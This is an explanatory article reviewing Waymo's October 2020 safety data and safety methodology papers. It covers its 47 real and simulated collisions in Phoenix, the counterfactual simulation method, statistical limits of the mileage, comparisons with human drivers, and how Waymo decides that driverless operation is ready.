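# Waymo's October 2020 safety data and safety methodology papers

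## What Waymo published in October 2020, and why

Waymo is the self-driving car company of Alphabet, Google's parent. It began in 2009 as the Google Self-Driving Car Project, and by 2020 it ran a taxi service, Waymo One, in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. On 30 October 2020 it published two papers on the safety of its cars. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) lists all 47 contacts between a Waymo car and another object or person over about 6.1 million miles of automated driving, including those that occurred only in simulation. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes how the company decides whether its system is ready to drive without a human.

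On 8 October, three weeks before the papers came out, Waymo opened rides with nobody in the driver's seat to ordinary Waymo One customers (Waymo, 2020). Earlier that year, only 5 to 10% of its rides had no employee or contractor at the wheel, and the passengers on those rides came from a small group who had signed non-disclosure agreements. Now customers could bring friends and tell anyone what the ride was like. Waymo started with existing customers and planned to admit new ones through its app over the following weeks. According to Transport Topics' *Waymo Begins Fully Driverless Rides for All Arizona Customers*, the cars came from a fleet of more than 300 minivans and operated within an area of roughly 50 square miles.

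### The terms

Waymo took most of its vocabulary from SAE International, an engineering association that publishes standard definitions for driving automation. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that can do all the driving: steering, braking, accelerating, monitoring the road, planning manoeuvres, signalling, and responding to objects and events. Driving, in this sense, does not include choosing the destination or scheduling the trip. Waymo calls its system the Waymo Driver.

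SAE also sorts automation into levels. At Level 2, the car can steer and control its speed at the same time, but the human must stay fully engaged. A Level 3 system drives itself in some circumstances, with a human ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system doesn't need that human as long as the car stays within the conditions it was designed for, and a Level 5 system has no such limits. Waymo builds Level 4 systems because, according to Webb and Smith, early tests of systems that relied on human intervention convinced the company that it would do better not to depend on a human driver at all.

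A Level 4 system's operational design domain consists of the places, roads, speeds, weather and times in which it is designed to drive. A good record in one domain, such as dry suburban streets, is weak evidence about safety in another, such as snowy roads or freeways. Webb and colleagues therefore hold that developers can measure safety only for a particular domain.

Within its domain, a Waymo car could run either with a trained operator or driverless. The operator, an employee or contractor, sat in the driver's seat, watched the system and could take over at any moment, but did not steer or navigate while the system was on. In driverless operation, no human driver was available in the car or remotely. Waymo's remote fleet response team could give the car information and direction, but the automated system still performed the whole driving task.

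Schwall and colleagues use "disengagement" for any switch out of automated driving, whether routine or urgent, and say that only a tiny fraction of disengagements had to do with safety. California law defined the word more narrowly. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a deactivation counts only when the technology fails or when safety requires someone to end automated driving. Counts made under the two definitions are therefore not comparable.

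### What the public could know before then

In October 2020 no federal rule required developers of automated cars to report their crashes or mileage. According to Daily Herald's *Waymo seeks to calm doubts about driverless cars with data trove*, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety agency, had put forward a "non-regulatory approach" in 2017 and left the industry to design its own practices for testing and deployment. State rules varied, and Insurance Journal's *U.S. to Publicly Share Autonomous Vehicle Testing Data* (2020) noted that the country had no central list of where companies were testing.

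NHTSA responded that summer with AV TEST (Automated Vehicle Transparency and Engagement for Safe Testing), a website where companies and states could voluntarily post information. Waymo was among the first nine companies to join, according to NHTSA's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Elaine L. Chao Announces First Participants*. Eight states also joined, but not Arizona, where Waymo carried passengers in driverless vehicles. The site was meant mainly for test locations, dates, vehicle counts and routes. Participants filled in even these unevenly, and readers could not calculate a crash rate from such entries. For example, VentureBeat found that Waymo had listed "Rain Testing" in Florida without giving the number or models of the vehicles.

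California required more from companies testing there. They had to report within ten days any collision that caused injury or property damage (Fenwick, *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road*). They also had to file a yearly report of their disengagements, the circumstances of each, and the miles each car had driven. Every winter, newspapers quoted a figure derived from these filings, miles per disengagement. For 2019 it was 13,219 for Waymo and 12,221 for its rival Cruise. Claims Journal (2020) called the reports the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public.

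When the 2019 figures came out, Waymo wrote on Twitter that the metric "does not provide relevant insights into the capabilities of the Waymo Driver". The complaint was reasonable, because a company can improve its figure by testing somewhere easier, such as a quiet highway instead of a congested city centre. Chris Urmson, a former head of Google's self-driving team who by then ran a competitor, Aurora, told Claims Journal that the metric could also make operators reluctant to switch the system on. Even the spokesman for California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which collected the reports, said they were not intended for comparing companies. Jim McPherson, a lawyer specialising in automated vehicles, accepted some of the objections but found others disingenuous, because the companies explained so little about the circumstances of each disengagement.

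Regulations that the California DMV adopted on 28 April 2026 end the disengagement reports and instead require data on system failures, hard braking and stranded vehicles, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). One reason the DMV gave, in its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, was that companies had been over-reporting routine deactivations that had no bearing on safety.

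California's disclosure rules did not cover Waymo's rides in Phoenix, and Arizona had no disclosure requirements of its own. Passengers there could read Waymo's Safety Report, first issued in 2017 and updated in September 2020, which described the technology and the company's safety processes. VentureBeat reported that some advocates thought Waymo's reports looked more like marketing material than regulatory filings.

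Eight months after the two papers, federal regulators began requiring companies to report crashes. Under NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), dated 29 June 2021, companies had to report crashes that met certain criteria, such as an airbag deployment or an injury needing hospital treatment, within a day of learning of them. They had to report other crashes of automated driving systems monthly. The order covered impacts that caused, or allegedly caused, damage, injury or death. Waymo's 2020 safety data paper also counted harmless contact, such as a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car.

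### Why Waymo published

In March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, part of the metropolitan area where Waymo chose to run its service. Arizona shut down Uber's testing in the state, and in 2020 the car's safety driver was charged with negligent homicide. In the Daily Herald's view, the death created an implicit standard of zero fatalities for every self-driving developer in Arizona.

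Polls also showed public doubt about self-driving cars. Nearly half the respondents to a 2020 survey for the advocacy group Partners for Automated Vehicle Education said they would never get into a self-driving taxi. VentureBeat also cited three studies from 2018 that each found most people were unconvinced that driverless cars were safe.

Waymo openly sought to change this. Schwall and colleagues write that the company's goal of reducing road injuries depends on public acceptance as well as on how well the cars drive, and that they intend their paper to encourage discussion that would lead to "greater public confidence in AVs" (automated vehicles). Waymo wrote about trust and transparency in similar terms in its announcement, *Sharing our safety framework for fully autonomous operations*.

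The other stated aim concerned standards. Waymo pointed out that there was no agreed way to evaluate the safety of an automated vehicle. Webb and colleagues reviewed the main proposals, including industry standards, mathematical rules for keeping a safe distance, and frameworks from the research organisation RAND, and concluded that none gave a widely accepted answer to the question "How safe is safe enough?" Waymo invited experts to comment and urged its competitors to publish their own frameworks. Schwall and his co-authors suggested that the example of publishing such data would probably matter more in the long run than the data themselves.

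The timing also mattered politically, because the papers appeared days before a national election that could have brought in much stricter regulation. George Ivanov, Waymo's head of international policy and government affairs, told reporters that one question for the company was "how strong some of the opposition will be to this technology", and the other was how far new laws or regulations might help it. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but Waymo wanted to reassure people and also chose which miles to count, so it matters exactly what those miles were.

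### Four mileage figures

Four numbers recur in the papers and in the coverage of them, and they are easy to confuse.

| Miles | Kind of driving | Place | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 20 million | All automated driving on public roads, mostly with a trained operator | More than 25 cities | 2009 to September 2020 |
| 6.1 million | With a trained operator | Metro Phoenix | Calendar year 2019 |
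| 65,000 | Driverless | Metro Phoenix | January 2019 to September 2020 |
| 74,000 | Driverless | Everywhere | All years to September 2020 |

The road-data paper uses data from 6.1 million miles and a separate 65,000 miles of driving, a little under 6.2 million in total. The methods section lists the two figures separately, and Waymo called the 65,000 miles "additional". The abstract can be read as though the smaller number were part of the larger, and several news reports put it that way.

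The overlap hardly affects the total. Driverless operation supplied about 1% of the miles. For the other 99%, a trained operator sat in the car, ready to prevent a collision, so Waymo had to use simulation to estimate what would have happened if the operator had not intervened. Waymo said its data represented over 500 years of driving for the average licensed American, of which the driverless portion makes up a little more than five years.

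The 65,000-mile and 74,000-mile counts both stop at the end of September 2020, so the roughly 9,000-mile difference must come from driving before 2019 or outside the Phoenix domain. Some of it would be from Austin, Texas, where Waymo first sent a car onto public roads without an operator in 2015. Schwall and colleagues left that early driving out of their data because the vehicle and the operational design domain had both changed since.

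### Where and when the cars drove

Chrysler Pacifica minivans fitted with Waymo's system drove all the miles in the road-data paper. The driverless domain was in the East Valley, the suburban eastern side of metropolitan Phoenix, on roads with speed limits of up to 45 miles per hour. The "high-speed roads" that Waymo mentioned for driverless rides in its 8 October announcement were therefore large suburban streets, not freeways. The cars ran day and night but not in bad weather, such as heavy rain and dust storms.

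The 6.1 million operator miles come from this same domain. This is a strength of the data, because adding miles from San Francisco or from freeways would have made the record less relevant to the trips that Waymo's driverless passengers were taking. However, the record applies to only one kind of place. The Daily Herald reported that Waymo gave its choice of roads as one reason not to compare its figures with general accident rates.

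The choice of dates is harder to assess. For driving with operators, Waymo used all of 2019 so that seasonal differences would even out. It left out 2020 because much of that year's driving took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when traffic in the area was not typical. Excluding 2020 was reasonable, but it kept readers from seeing whether the record had since improved or worsened. The data also mostly describe the system as it was in 2019, while the customers who hailed a car in October 2020 rode with later software.

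Waymo did not apply the same rule to its driverless miles, which cover the first nine months of 2020, including the pandemic. Schwall and colleagues explain that they extended the period to include the company's only collision in driverless operation, which happened that September. Leaving it out would have given Waymo a driverless record with no collisions, so the decision is to the company's credit. But it makes one collision in 65,000 miles a poor basis for a crash rate, because a period whose end date is chosen to include a collision will tend to show a higher rate than one with a date fixed in advance. A single collision would be very little evidence even if the end date had been fixed.

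## The 47 contacts on the road and in simulation

Operators sat in the cars for nearly all the miles, so real contacts alone would partly reflect their skill. Waymo therefore added counterfactual, or "what if", simulation, replaying each disengagement as though the operator had left the system on. Of the 47 contacts, 29 came from simulation.

### How the simulation works

Schwall and colleagues explain the method with a hypothetical case. A Waymo car, with another car behind it, detects a pedestrian on the sidewalk near a crosswalk and starts to slow down. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't trying to cross, switches off automated driving, and returns to the original speed. The car behind doesn't have to brake.

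To find out what the system would have done, Waymo gives a simulator the car's position, orientation, velocity and acceleration from just before the disengagement, and the recorded sensor data, then runs the driving software from that point. In the example, the simulated car slows considerably for the pedestrian before continuing. Waymo ran the software version the car had been using. A newer version would have had an unfair advantage, because Waymo had used the 2019 disengagements to improve it.

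Waymo then compares the simulated car's path with the recorded paths of other road users. In the example, the following car's path runs through the simulated Waymo car, because in reality its driver had no reason to slow down. But that driver would probably have braked if the car in front had, so an overlap is only a sign that a collision was possible.

Where paths overlap, Waymo replaces the other road user's recorded path with a modelled human reaction. It has separate models for heavy trucks, pedestrians and cyclists, and for different situations, such as a vehicle braking ahead or someone emerging from behind an obstruction. When events depart from what the modelled person would have expected, he or she brakes or swerves after a response time and within human limits. Waymo calibrated these models with data from real collisions and near-collisions. If the two paths still meet, Waymo counts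 a contact and estimates its severity from the object, the speed and the angle of impact.

Everything up to the disengagement really happened, and the simulation covers only the next few seconds, which makes it more realistic than a wholly invented scenario. The simulated human reaction is the weakest part, and outsiders can't rerun the models because they are proprietary.

The published results are based on a single fixed reaction to each input, but real drivers differ, and the same driver's attention varies. For example, a disengagement that would have led to a crash one time in five would count as either one crash or none. Schwall and colleagues suggest that a future version could assign probabilities to a range of outcomes for each event, though this would be more complex.

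The choice of human model can change the results completely. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) simulated one car following another that braked. The default settings of a common driver model produced no collisions because the modelled driver kept such a large gap, so the paper used a mixture of timid and aggressive drivers instead. Waymo's replays avoid this problem because they start from the gaps that existed on the road, but the response times and braking still come from a model.

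Schwall and colleagues accept that the simulations can be wrong in either direction. In some of the 29 simulated contacts, a real driver might have reacted better than the model and avoided the contact. Other disengagements that were harmless in simulation might have ended in a collision if the other driver had been distracted at the critical moment.

The second kind of error could matter a lot because there were so many disengagements. The paper doesn't give their number, but it states that more than 99.9% led to no simulated contact. In 27 cases, a disengagement prevented a contact that then occurred in simulation. If those 27 were less than 0.1% of the total, there must have been over 27,000 disengagements, or at least one every 226 miles. Waymo reported one every 13,219 miles in California, under the state's narrower definition. Most of the 27,000 were presumably routine, but if each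 had carried even a one-in-a-thousand risk of a contact that the fixed model missed, that would add about 27 contacts to the 47.

The simulation also stops at the first impact, although a car knocked into another lane might be hit again. Schwall and colleagues checked police-reported collisions between vehicles in the area where Waymo operated. In 99% of them, no later impact was worse than the first. For fatal collisions the figure was 95%, so leaving out later impacts matters somewhat more for the worst crashes.

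### What the contacts were

Waymo graded every contact on a scale from ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics. S0 means no injury is expected, and S3 means critical injuries are possible. A contact counts as S1 if it had at least a 10% chance of causing an injury at the lowest level or higher on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, a standard medical ranking. Waymo graded both real and simulated collisions from each vehicle's change in velocity and the direction of the force, so the grades are estimates of how likely injury was, not records of actual injuries.

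Since S1 covers a wide range of severity, Schwall and colleagues divided it by whether an airbag went off, or would have been expected to, in any vehicle involved.

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated | S0 | S1, no airbag | S1, airbag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Angled (crossing or turning) | 1 | 14 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 15 |
| Sideswipe, same direction | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
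| Pedestrian or cyclist | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 18 | 29 | 30 | 9 | 8 | 47 |

No contact reached severity S2 or S3. The paper has a couple of small inconsistencies. One passage describes all ten sideswipes as simulated, but the total of 18 actual contacts is correct only if one sideswipe was real.

Of the 47 contacts, 20 happened on the road and 27 only in simulation. Waymo reported the split as 18 and 29 because it counted two of the real contacts under their simulated outcomes. In those two, the operator had taken over before the impact, and the simulation showed that the collision would have been moderately worse without the takeover. Safety drivers avoided 27 contacts and made two less severe, although a Reuters report by Lee (2020) stated that they had avoided 29 incidents.

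Of the 18 actual contacts, 14 were rear-end collisions, all with another vehicle hitting the Waymo car. Nearly all the angled collisions happened only in simulation, probably because an operator can brake or steer to avoid a car pulling out ahead but can do little about one coming from behind. The simulated contacts were also more severe, with 13 of the 29 rated S1, compared with 4 of the 18 actual ones. Someone who looked only at the actual collisions would therefore miss the more dangerous situations that driverless cars would have to handle alone.

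In ten of the rear-end collisions, the Waymo car was waiting at traffic controls, slowing gradually or making a right turn, and the other vehicle hit it at a relative speed of less than 6 mph. The only time a Waymo car hit the vehicle in front was in simulation, at 1 mph, after a driver swerved in ahead of it and braked hard for no visible reason. Schwall told reporters that Waymo's cars in Phoenix were not rear-ended more often than the average human-driven vehicle there, but the paper doesn't include the analysis behind this claim.

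In 11 of the 15 angled collisions, another vehicle failed to yield to a Waymo car that was going straight. In the other four, all simulated, the Waymo car was slowing for a right turn with its signal on when a driver behind tried to pass it on the right. The operator took over each time, but otherwise the software would have turned into the passing car.

In all three contacts with pedestrians or cyclists, the Waymo car slowed and stopped, and the person then walked or rode into its right side at low speed. Schwall and colleagues think the car may have stopped in a way the person didn't expect. They take this as a reason to make the cars more predictable.

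No Waymo car left the road, rolled over, hit a fixed object, or struck a pedestrian or cyclist, even in simulation. On urban roads with speed limits of up to 45 mph, these kinds of crashes account for about 60% of fatal collisions involving human drivers. Their absence is encouraging, especially because running off the road usually depends more on the driver than on anyone else. But Waymo's cars drove too few miles for this to be strong evidence about fatal crashes.

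### The most serious events

Schwall and colleagues label the eight contacts with actual or expected airbag deployment as Events A to H, and attribute a driving error or traffic violation to the other driver in each. Three happened on the road and five in simulation.

Event B was the only collision in driverless operation. The Waymo car was slowing gradually when another vehicle hit it from behind. The other vehicle's airbag deployed.

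In Event E, a car ran a red light at 36 mph and collided with a Waymo car that was crossing on green. The Waymo car's side airbags deployed, and no other real collision set off any airbags in a Waymo car.

In Event A, a vehicle came towards the Waymo car in the wrong lane late at night. In simulation, the Waymo car braked to a complete stop, and the other vehicle hit it head-on at 29 mph. Waymo assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to react, so it kept that vehicle on its real path. The paper doesn't explain how the two vehicles missed each other on the road, as Brad Templeton also noticed in *New Waymo data shows superhuman safety* (2020). Since the other vehicle's path was the same in both cases, the operator probably moved the Waymo car out of the way. If so, the software's response of stopping in its lane was lawful and cautious but worse than the operator's.

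In the most severe event, Event H, an oncoming driver turned left across the path of a Waymo car that was approaching an intersection with the right of way. The Waymo car was travelling at 41 mph, according to Discover's *Waymo Reveals Every Collision Involving Its Self-Driving Cars in Phoenix* (2020). The operator took over and prevented a collision. In simulation, the software braked fully only just before the intersection, and the car was still travelling at 29 mph at impact. Schwall and colleagues put this close to the boundary between S1 and S2, so the finding of no S2 events depends on a fairly fine estimate.

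The Daily Herald pointed out that the operators did better than the software in all the purely simulated cases. Ordinary drivers might not have. Waymo chose operators with good driving records, trained them in defensive driving, restricted their phone use and monitored them for drowsiness. The operators also only had to watch for trouble, while an ordinary driver has to steer and navigate as well.

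### What the numbers can support

Schwall and colleagues published counts rather than rates. Dividing 6.1 million miles by the 18 actual contacts gives one contact every 339,000 miles for cars that mostly had an operator ready to help. Dividing by all 47 actual and simulated contacts gives one every 130,000 miles, which is the better estimate of how the system would have performed alone.

Forty-seven events are enough for a rough estimate of the contact rate. If contacts occur independently and at a steady rate, the 95% confidence interval is about 5.7 to 10.2 per million miles. This interval accounts for chance but not for errors in the simulation. It is consistent with the view in "Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data" that the mileage is enough to detect moderate to large differences in how often S0 and S1 events happen. Waymo uses these frequencies to track whether its system is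 improving over the longer term.

There were no severe (S2 or S3) events in 6.1 million miles, but the true rate could still be above zero. With no events, the 95% upper bound is roughly three divided by the mileage, or 49 per 100 million miles. If Waymo had classed Event H as S2, the bound would have been about 78.

Templeton puts the human fatality rate at about one death every 80 million miles, or 1.25 per 100 million. The limit on S2 and S3 events isn't directly comparable because it includes injuries that people survive. But it is also a limit on deaths, and it is about 40 times the human fatality rate. At the human rate, drivers would complete 6.1 million miles without a death about 93% of the time. Waymo's record of no deaths is therefore what we would expect from a system as safe as an average driver, and also from one several times worse.

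Waymo would have needed to drive about 240 million miles without a death to bring the upper bound down to the human fatality rate. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, cites a similar calculation from RAND, in which 100 vehicles would have to drive continuously for 12.5 years. Schwall and colleagues state that their mileage can't support meaningful conclusions about how often S2 and S3 events occur. For these events, Waymo relied on other methods, including collision-avoidance tests in simulation and on closed courses.

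The driverless record is weaker still. One contact in 65,000 miles is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any rate from one contact every 2.6 million miles to one every 12,000. This range doesn't account for Waymo having extended the period to include the collision. At the overall rate of one contact per 130,000 miles, we would expect half a contact in that distance, so a single contact is almost no evidence of whether the cars did better or worse without an operator.

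### Why comparison with human drivers is difficult

Schwall and colleagues warn against comparing the 47 contacts with police statistics. Their count includes vehicles touching at under 2 mph and people walking into a stationary car, and Waymo says that most of the incidents it listed were minor events of this kind, which typically go unreported to police. Human drivers also fail to report many crashes that do cause damage, and the size of the correction needed is uncertain because estimates differ. Schwall and colleagues cite a federal estimate that 60% of crashes with only property damage go unreported, while Goodall cites an estimate that drivers never report 24% of them and police fail to log another 24%.

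Naturalistic driving studies offer a closer match. Researchers put cameras and sensors in people's own cars to record how they drive, including crashes that nobody reports. Goodall used the largest American study of this kind, with about 3,500 drivers, and adjusted the results for age. Away from freeways, drivers had 776 crashes per 100 million miles that were serious enough to report to the police, and 3,231 when minor crashes were included.

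Waymo's 47 contacts equal about 770 per 100 million miles. That rate is about a quarter of the broader human figure but no lower than the narrower one. The broader figure is the more suitable comparison because most of Waymo's contacts were also minor, but it comes from roads across the country and from drivers recorded between 2012 and 2014.

Airbag deployment rates are no easier to compare. Waymo's eight events work out to about 131 per 100 million miles, while Goodall's figure for human drivers away from freeways is 26. But Waymo counted an event if an airbag deployed in any vehicle involved, and Schwall and colleagues caution that other sources may count only airbags in the vehicle under study. Three of the eight events happened on the road, and only one of those set off an airbag in the Waymo car.

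Despite these warnings, Schwall and colleagues write that Waymo's collision frequencies "compare favorably" with those from naturalistic studies. They don't publish the comparison, so readers can't see which contacts it included or how it allowed for the type of road. For the naturalistic data they cite Blanco, Atwood and colleagues' *Automated Vehicle Crash Rate Comparison Using Naturalistic Data* (2016), a study Google commissioned of its earlier self-driving cars. Virginia Tech's *National crash rate for conventional vehicles higher than crash rate of self-driving cars* (2016) summarises the findings as 3.2 crashes per million miles for Google's cars and an estimated 4.2 for human drivers, after adjustments for severity and unreported crashes. There were too few severe crashes to say with confidence whether Google's cars had fewer of those. Schwall and colleagues invite other researchers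 to draw their own conclusions from the 2019 events, but caution that assembling human data that matches Waymo's roads might take considerable work.

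## How Waymo said it decides that its cars are ready

By 2020 Waymo had not driven nearly far enough to show how often its cars would be in severe crashes, so it had to decide on other grounds whether to remove the human operator. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* describes those grounds, including which tests Waymo runs and who approves the results. It doesn't report any scores, so it is evidence about Waymo's process and not about outcomes. A careful process makes a safe car more likely, but a company can follow one and still set its standards too low or overlook a hazard.

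### Why existing standards were not enough

Webb and colleagues drew on several published standards but relied on none of them alone. ISO 26262, the source of the severity scale for the 47 contacts, deals with malfunctioning electronics. A self-driving car can also crash when every part works, for example because the software misjudges what a cyclist will do. ISO/PAS 21448 covers such hazards, but mainly for driver-assistance features, and it states that higher levels of automation might need further measures. UL 4600 calls for a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe. The standard lets the developer choose the design process and the tests.

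Mileage alone would take too long, so Waymo combined several methods, which its paper groups under three layers: hardware, driving behaviour and operations.

### Hardware

Waymo bought finished cars from established manufacturers and added its own sensors and computers. If the power brakes or steering fail in an ordinary car, the driver can still push the pedal or turn the wheel with more force, but a driverless car needs a second system. Waymo considered the failure rates of the available single systems too high, so it specified redundant braking and steering actuators, the devices that operate the brakes and turn the wheels.

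A backup computer can bring the car to a safe stop if the main one fails. The response to a fault depends on its severity and on the surrounding traffic. After a total failure, low-level computers apply the brakes. After a milder fault, the software can drive the car to a suitable place, such as a side street, and park to wait for roadside assistance.

Engineers can write precise requirements for such parts, including how far ahead the sensors must detect objects at a given speed, and then test each one. Waymo evaluates driving behaviour differently because nobody can list everything other road users might do.

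### Hazard analysis

Waymo judges its driving software on whether it avoids crashes, completes trips and obeys traffic rules. Engineers start with hazard analysis, looking for possible causes of harm early in the design. One established method, fault tree analysis, starts from an accident and works back to the failures that could produce it. Another, failure mode and effects analysis, starts from a failed part and works out what effects the failure could have.

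Analysts use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find dangerous interactions between parts of a system, including those that occur when nothing has failed. They list the commands that control the system and ask when each would be unsafe. Braking, for example, could be dangerous if it came too late, or if it came for no reason while another car was following closely. The analysts then write requirements to prevent those cases.

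The 2020 paper has no worked example of STPA, but *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo applied it to its own test track. Analysts considered what each participant could do wrong at every step of a test. One resulting safeguard was to have a second coordinator review the test plan.

### Collision-avoidance tests

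Webb and colleagues give the most detail about Waymo's tests of emergencies that another road user causes, such as by running a red light. Waymo puts the software through thousands of simulated situations in which it must brake or swerve immediately. It then compares the results with those of a simulated human, whose reactions it modelled on recordings of real drivers. The 2020 paper gives few further details because Waymo treated the specific scenarios and metrics as proprietary.

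Kusano and colleagues describe much of the missing method. Waymo combines types of road user, road layout and manoeuvre into a systematic list of possible conflicts. It removes those that couldn't happen in the operational design domain and checks the list against crash databases. Staff then stage many of the conflicts on a closed track, using dummies where people would be at risk, and record what the car's sensors detect. Engineers can later change another vehicle's position or speed in the recording to turn a safe encounter into an emergency. For scenes too dangerous or impractical to stage, they simulate the sensor data as well.

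Waymo calls its simulated human NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that no real driver performs at this level, because everyone looks away from the road at times. Waymo also simulates NIEON braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best result rather than modeling how a driver would choose. In reconstructions of fatal crashes where it was responding to someone else's mistake, NIEON reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%.

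To pass, Waymo's software must have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than NIEON in each group of similar scenarios. It must also do at least as well as NIEON in all the scenarios involving vehicles combined, and in all the scenarios involving pedestrians and cyclists combined. A collision between vehicles counts as a serious-injury event if the injury model predicts at least a 5% chance of an injury at level 3 or higher on the Abbreviated Injury Scale. The cut-off is 1.5% for child pedestrians and 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Before driverless rides began in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo ran more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups, and the software met the standard.

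People still have to interpret the scores. One software release braked earlier and harder for pedestrians crossing in front of the car than the previous version, which had braked lightly and passed close to them. Simulated collisions in that group of scenarios went up, but Waymo examined the cases, judged the new behaviour more cautious and kept it because the software still passed.

The library of scenarios also had gaps. Waymo reviewed 419 simulated collisions from road testing in which its car was responding to someone else, and 106 of them had no match in the library. In 46 of the 106, a vehicle pulled out of a parking space or driveway in a way the library didn't cover. Waymo added the missing cases, but the library had missed a quarter of the collisions, a large share, which supports Waymo's view that scenario tests aren't enough by themselves. These tests also leave out sensor failures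 and conflicts that the Waymo car starts. Because Waymo doesn't weight the scenarios by how often they occur, nobody can turn the scores into a crash rate.

### Simulated deployments and the human benchmark

Waymo estimates crash rates with what it calls simulated deployments, which predict how the system would perform in a particular domain without an operator. In the first kind, a new software version re-drives old trips from recorded logs. This is fast, and individual developers can run it. But if the new software does something the original car didn't, Waymo has to model how everyone nearby would have reacted.

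The second kind uses real driving with an operator and simulates only what follows a disengagement, as Schwall and colleagues did for the road data. It is slower but more believable, because the software drove almost all the miles in the real world. Waymo uses both kinds and checks the simulator against closed-course tests, for example to confirm that the simulated car brakes like the real one.

Both kinds produce predicted collision rates at different levels of severity, and Waymo compares these rates with a human benchmark. Webb and colleagues considered a driving test too easy, because it covers basic skills in normal traffic but not imminent crashes or vehicle failures, and new drivers keep learning after they pass. A comparison with people at their worst would also prove too little. Webb and colleagues write that an automated system's safety "would not be in question" if it were enough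 not to get drunk or fall asleep.

Webb and colleagues chose a "nominal safe driver", with benchmarks that Waymo adjusts to each domain. The term is less exact than it sounds, because they don't give this driver a crash rate or a reaction time. They also concede that experts can disagree about any model of human driving. Crash statistics include drunk and distracted drivers, so a benchmark based on those statistics will be easier to beat than an attentive driver like NIEON unless Waymo corrects for this. Webb and colleagues don't say whether it does.

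### Operations

When a Waymo car meets something it can't interpret, it can contact a remote assistant. The assistant may confirm what the car is seeing, add context or tell it to pull over. According to the 2020 paper, assistants only advised the car, and the system didn't need them for anything safety-critical or sensitive to delays.

Later disclosures mostly agree. The one exception is in The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), which reported that a specialised team in the United States could move a stopped vehicle. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that about 70 assistants were on duty for some 3,000 cars, so the cars must do nearly all their driving without help. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for the company's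 American centres and 250 for those abroad.

Bad advice is a separate risk. Every company that Senator Markey questioned claimed its system would ignore dangerous instructions, but his office said a National Transportation Safety Board investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car cast doubt on the claim.

Two programmes handle safety problems more generally. Before a release, the Risk Management Program ranks known problems by the risk that remains and makes specific teams responsible for resolving them. After a release, the Field Safety Program collects concerns from employees, passengers, suppliers and the public. Engineers are on call around the clock and can take some or all of the fleet off the road. Issues that need senior attention go to the Waymo Safety Board, which consists of executives from the safety, engineering and product teams.

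### Removing the operator

Waymo uses all these methods to make what it calls a readiness determination, its decision that a given version of the system may operate in a given place and mode. It reviews the removal of the trained operator in the most detail, because the car loses a human safeguard.

Waymo first specifies the software, vehicle, type of service and operational design domain, then sets performance criteria for that combination. Webb and colleagues describe the criteria as conservative rates that focus mainly on the most severe events. Residential streets with a 25 mph limit may need a different analysis from an area with a mix of speeds.

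Staff then review the results of each method, compare the expected performance with each criterion, and use their judgement to reach an overall assessment. For driverless operation, they also have to establish that the car can respond safely to its own failures without a human. If they find a critical problem, Waymo delays the launch until engineers have dealt with it.

One guiding principle for approval is the absence of unreasonable risk. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) quotes the definitions from ISO 26262. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and it is unreasonable if people would judge it unacceptable in context, according to "valid societal moral concepts". Engineers can estimate probability and severity, but how much risk to accept is partly a moral question.

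After approval, Waymo starts with a small area and few trips, and expands if the cars perform as expected. Webb and colleagues argue that this makes a launch quite different from putting a car on sale, because Waymo keeps control of its fleet and can quickly detect and fix problems. The argument holds for total harm, since a small fleet can do only limited damage before someone notices a fault, but it doesn't show that the risk per mile is acceptable.

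### What an outsider can check

The methodology paper doesn't give a number for any of the performance criteria. The process it describes would fit a company that required half the human injury rate or one that accepted twice that rate. Readers also can't see the scenarios or the scores, and the final step depends on the judgement of Waymo's staff. An outsider can therefore assess whether the methods are sensible, but can't check the conclusion that the system was ready.

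Waymo has a reasonable case for relying on judgement. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) write in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* that nobody can yet combine all the risks of such a complex system into one figure. For example, there is no common unit for measuring a cybersecurity weakness and a tendency to stop in awkward places. This explains why Waymo has no overall pass mark, but not why it keeps the pass marks for individual tests private.

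Of the later papers, the one by Kusano and colleagues comes closest to publishing a pass mark, because it gives both the rule and the injury cut-offs. However, it omits how fast NIEON reacts. In the model, the response time is a fixed amount plus a multiple of the time that the surprising event takes to develop. Waymo changes the fixed amount to make the test harder or easier, much like picking a quicker or slower person from the human population. It uses a quicker driver for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles, but the paper doesn't give either value, so outsiders can't tell how hard NIEON is to match.

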